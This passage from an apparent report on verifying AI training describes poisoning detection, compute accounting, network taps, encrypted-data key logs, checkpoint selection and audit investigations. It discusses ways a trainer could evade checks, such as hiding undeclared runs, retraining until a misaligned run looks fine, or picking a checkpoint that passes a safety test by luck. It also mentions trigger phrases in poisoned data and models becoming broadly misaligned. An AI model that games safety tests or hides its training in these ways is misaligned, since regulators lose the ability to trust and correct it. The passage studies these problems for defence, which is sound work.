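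They report near-certain detection for the amounts of added data that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. Smaller additions are harder to catch. If only 30 updates were false and each had an independent 1% chance of being checked, the certificate would have a 26% chance of exposing the fraud. Checking 10% of the updates would raise this to 96%, which seems feasible for a short fine-tuning job.

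The main weakness is that the checker runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or alter its behaviour, but a hospital with skilled engineers and a reason to cheat might do so. Running the checker in an enclave would replace that assumption with trust in the chip maker.

### Runs that nobody declared

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the check of a declared run into two parts. A declaration is *faithful* if running the declared program produces the declared results. It is *unique* if nobody could feasibly have produced it without running that program. Together, these properties show that the declared run happened, but they do not rule out that the trainer did another run elsewhere.

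*Compute accounting* is a way to estimate how much undeclared training could have taken place. The regulator estimates how many operations a data centre's GPUs could have performed in a month and subtracts those that the declared jobs needed. The remainder is an upper limit for everything else. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data, so the regulator can use re-runs to estimate how long the declared jobs should have taken.

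This works best for very large runs. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, so the hospital's fine-tuning of a model with eight billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The hidden 1% of a data centre in Gloria Z's example could perform 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, enough to repeat that job about 70,000 times. An accounting error too small to matter for a treaty could therefore hide many fine-tuning runs of this size.

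*Network taps* record the traffic between machines. A tap like the one in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design provides evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own software. Unexplained traffic would also suggest that the machines were doing other work. But a tap doesn't record work that stays inside one machine, and a single GPU is enough to fine-tune a model with eight billion weights.

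Inspectors can count the GPUs, look for cables that bypass the taps, and compare the equipment with purchase records and electricity use. Without inspections, compute accounting covers only the machines that the owner chose to declare. Inspections can't rule out a second site, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists a requirement that any model serving many people have a declared training history. An undeclared model would then be much less useful to its owner.

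The hospitals have an advantage over treaty inspectors because nobody can train on their encrypted notes without the decryption keys. If the notes leave the hospitals only in encrypted form, and a key service releases the keys only to approved enclaves, the service's log lists every run that used the keys. The regulator doesn't need to count the vendor's GPUs. The log does not cover training by a hospital on its own machines, where the notes are readable, or further training of the released weights on other data.

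### Discarded runs and chosen checkpoints

Developers rarely get a model right on the first attempt. In SciCheck, a scientist can experiment freely and publishes a specification only for a run that should count. The public record keeps every published attempt, including rejected ones, but not earlier experiments. Nguyen and colleagues say they do not verify how the scientist arrived at the specification.

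Experiments missing from a finished model's training records may contain important evidence. Google's report describes the run with the penalty on reasoning as small and not part of any production model. A regulator who received only the finished model's complete training records would not have learned of it.

Repeating a training run can also hide a problem. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became broadly misaligned in only one of their two training runs. A vendor who saw such a result could train again with a different random seed and submit the better model. That model might be safer, but the regulator would want to know that the same recipe had failed before.

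A single run also gives the vendor many models to choose from, because each checkpoint is a separate model. One of them may pass a safety test by luck, as with the 27 versions in the allergy test. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so trying another checkpoint adds less chance of a lucky pass than trying a separately trained version, but it requires no extra training. Testing with new questions after the vendor has committed to one checkpoint prevents the vendor from choosing a checkpoint by its score on those questions.

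Because stopping early can prevent misalignment, a regulator shouldn't just insist on the last checkpoint. The vendor could instead commit to a rule before training, such as taking the checkpoint with the lowest error on notes the hospitals had set aside. An enclave could then apply the rule and report how many checkpoints it compared. The key service's log would at least give the regulator a number to use when asking about earlier runs on the notes.

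### Tracing an unexpected behaviour to its cause

A regulator can prepare all the checks described above in advance. It cannot do this when investigating an unexpected behaviour, because each question depends on the previous answer.

Suppose the clinical assistant starts leaving kidney function out of its summaries. An investigator might first check whether the doctors' own summaries also left it out, which requires the notes. If they didn't, the investigator would next check whether the reward function favoured shorter summaries, which requires the code. If it did, the investigator might compare checkpoints on kidney patients' notes to find out when the omissions began. To confirm the cause, somebody would have to change the reward function and train again on the same notes. The investigator would have to go back and forth between the vendor and the hospitals, and either side could stop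 the investigation by refusing a request.

The auditor in a box could answer each of these questions once both sides had agreed to it. But nobody could have written the whole list in advance, and the successful auditors in the auditing experiments also used early findings to decide what to do next. An owner who must approve every question also learns what the investigator suspects, which is a problem if the investigator suspects that owner of wrongdoing.

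Every answer also discloses something, and answers that identify a cause more precisely tend to disclose more. A vendor that receives a list of the notes that most influenced a bad summary learns about particular patients. The influence scores depend on the model's gradients, so a hospital that collected enough scores might learn about the vendor's weights.

Differential privacy can limit this disclosure, but it makes the answers less useful. Suppose the hospitals allow ε = 0.1 for each count, and one patient can change a count by at most one. The standard method adds noise that typically shifts the result by about ten. An investigator could still notice 300 unusual patients, but not three. After 50 such questions, the combined guarantee is ε = 5, which is already fairly weak. The hospitals might reasonably refuse further questions, even if the investigator had only just learned what to ask.

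Some faults are easier to investigate in a rehearsal. Before the real training, the vendor could run the same program on synthetic notes, or on notes from patients who had agreed to let its engineers read them. The vendor would then hold the code, the data and the logs, as Google did, and could ask as many questions as it liked. A rehearsal would have a good chance of revealing a penalty on the assistant's reasoning, because that fault lies in the program, but it would not reveal a trigger phrase that exists only in the hospitals' real notes.
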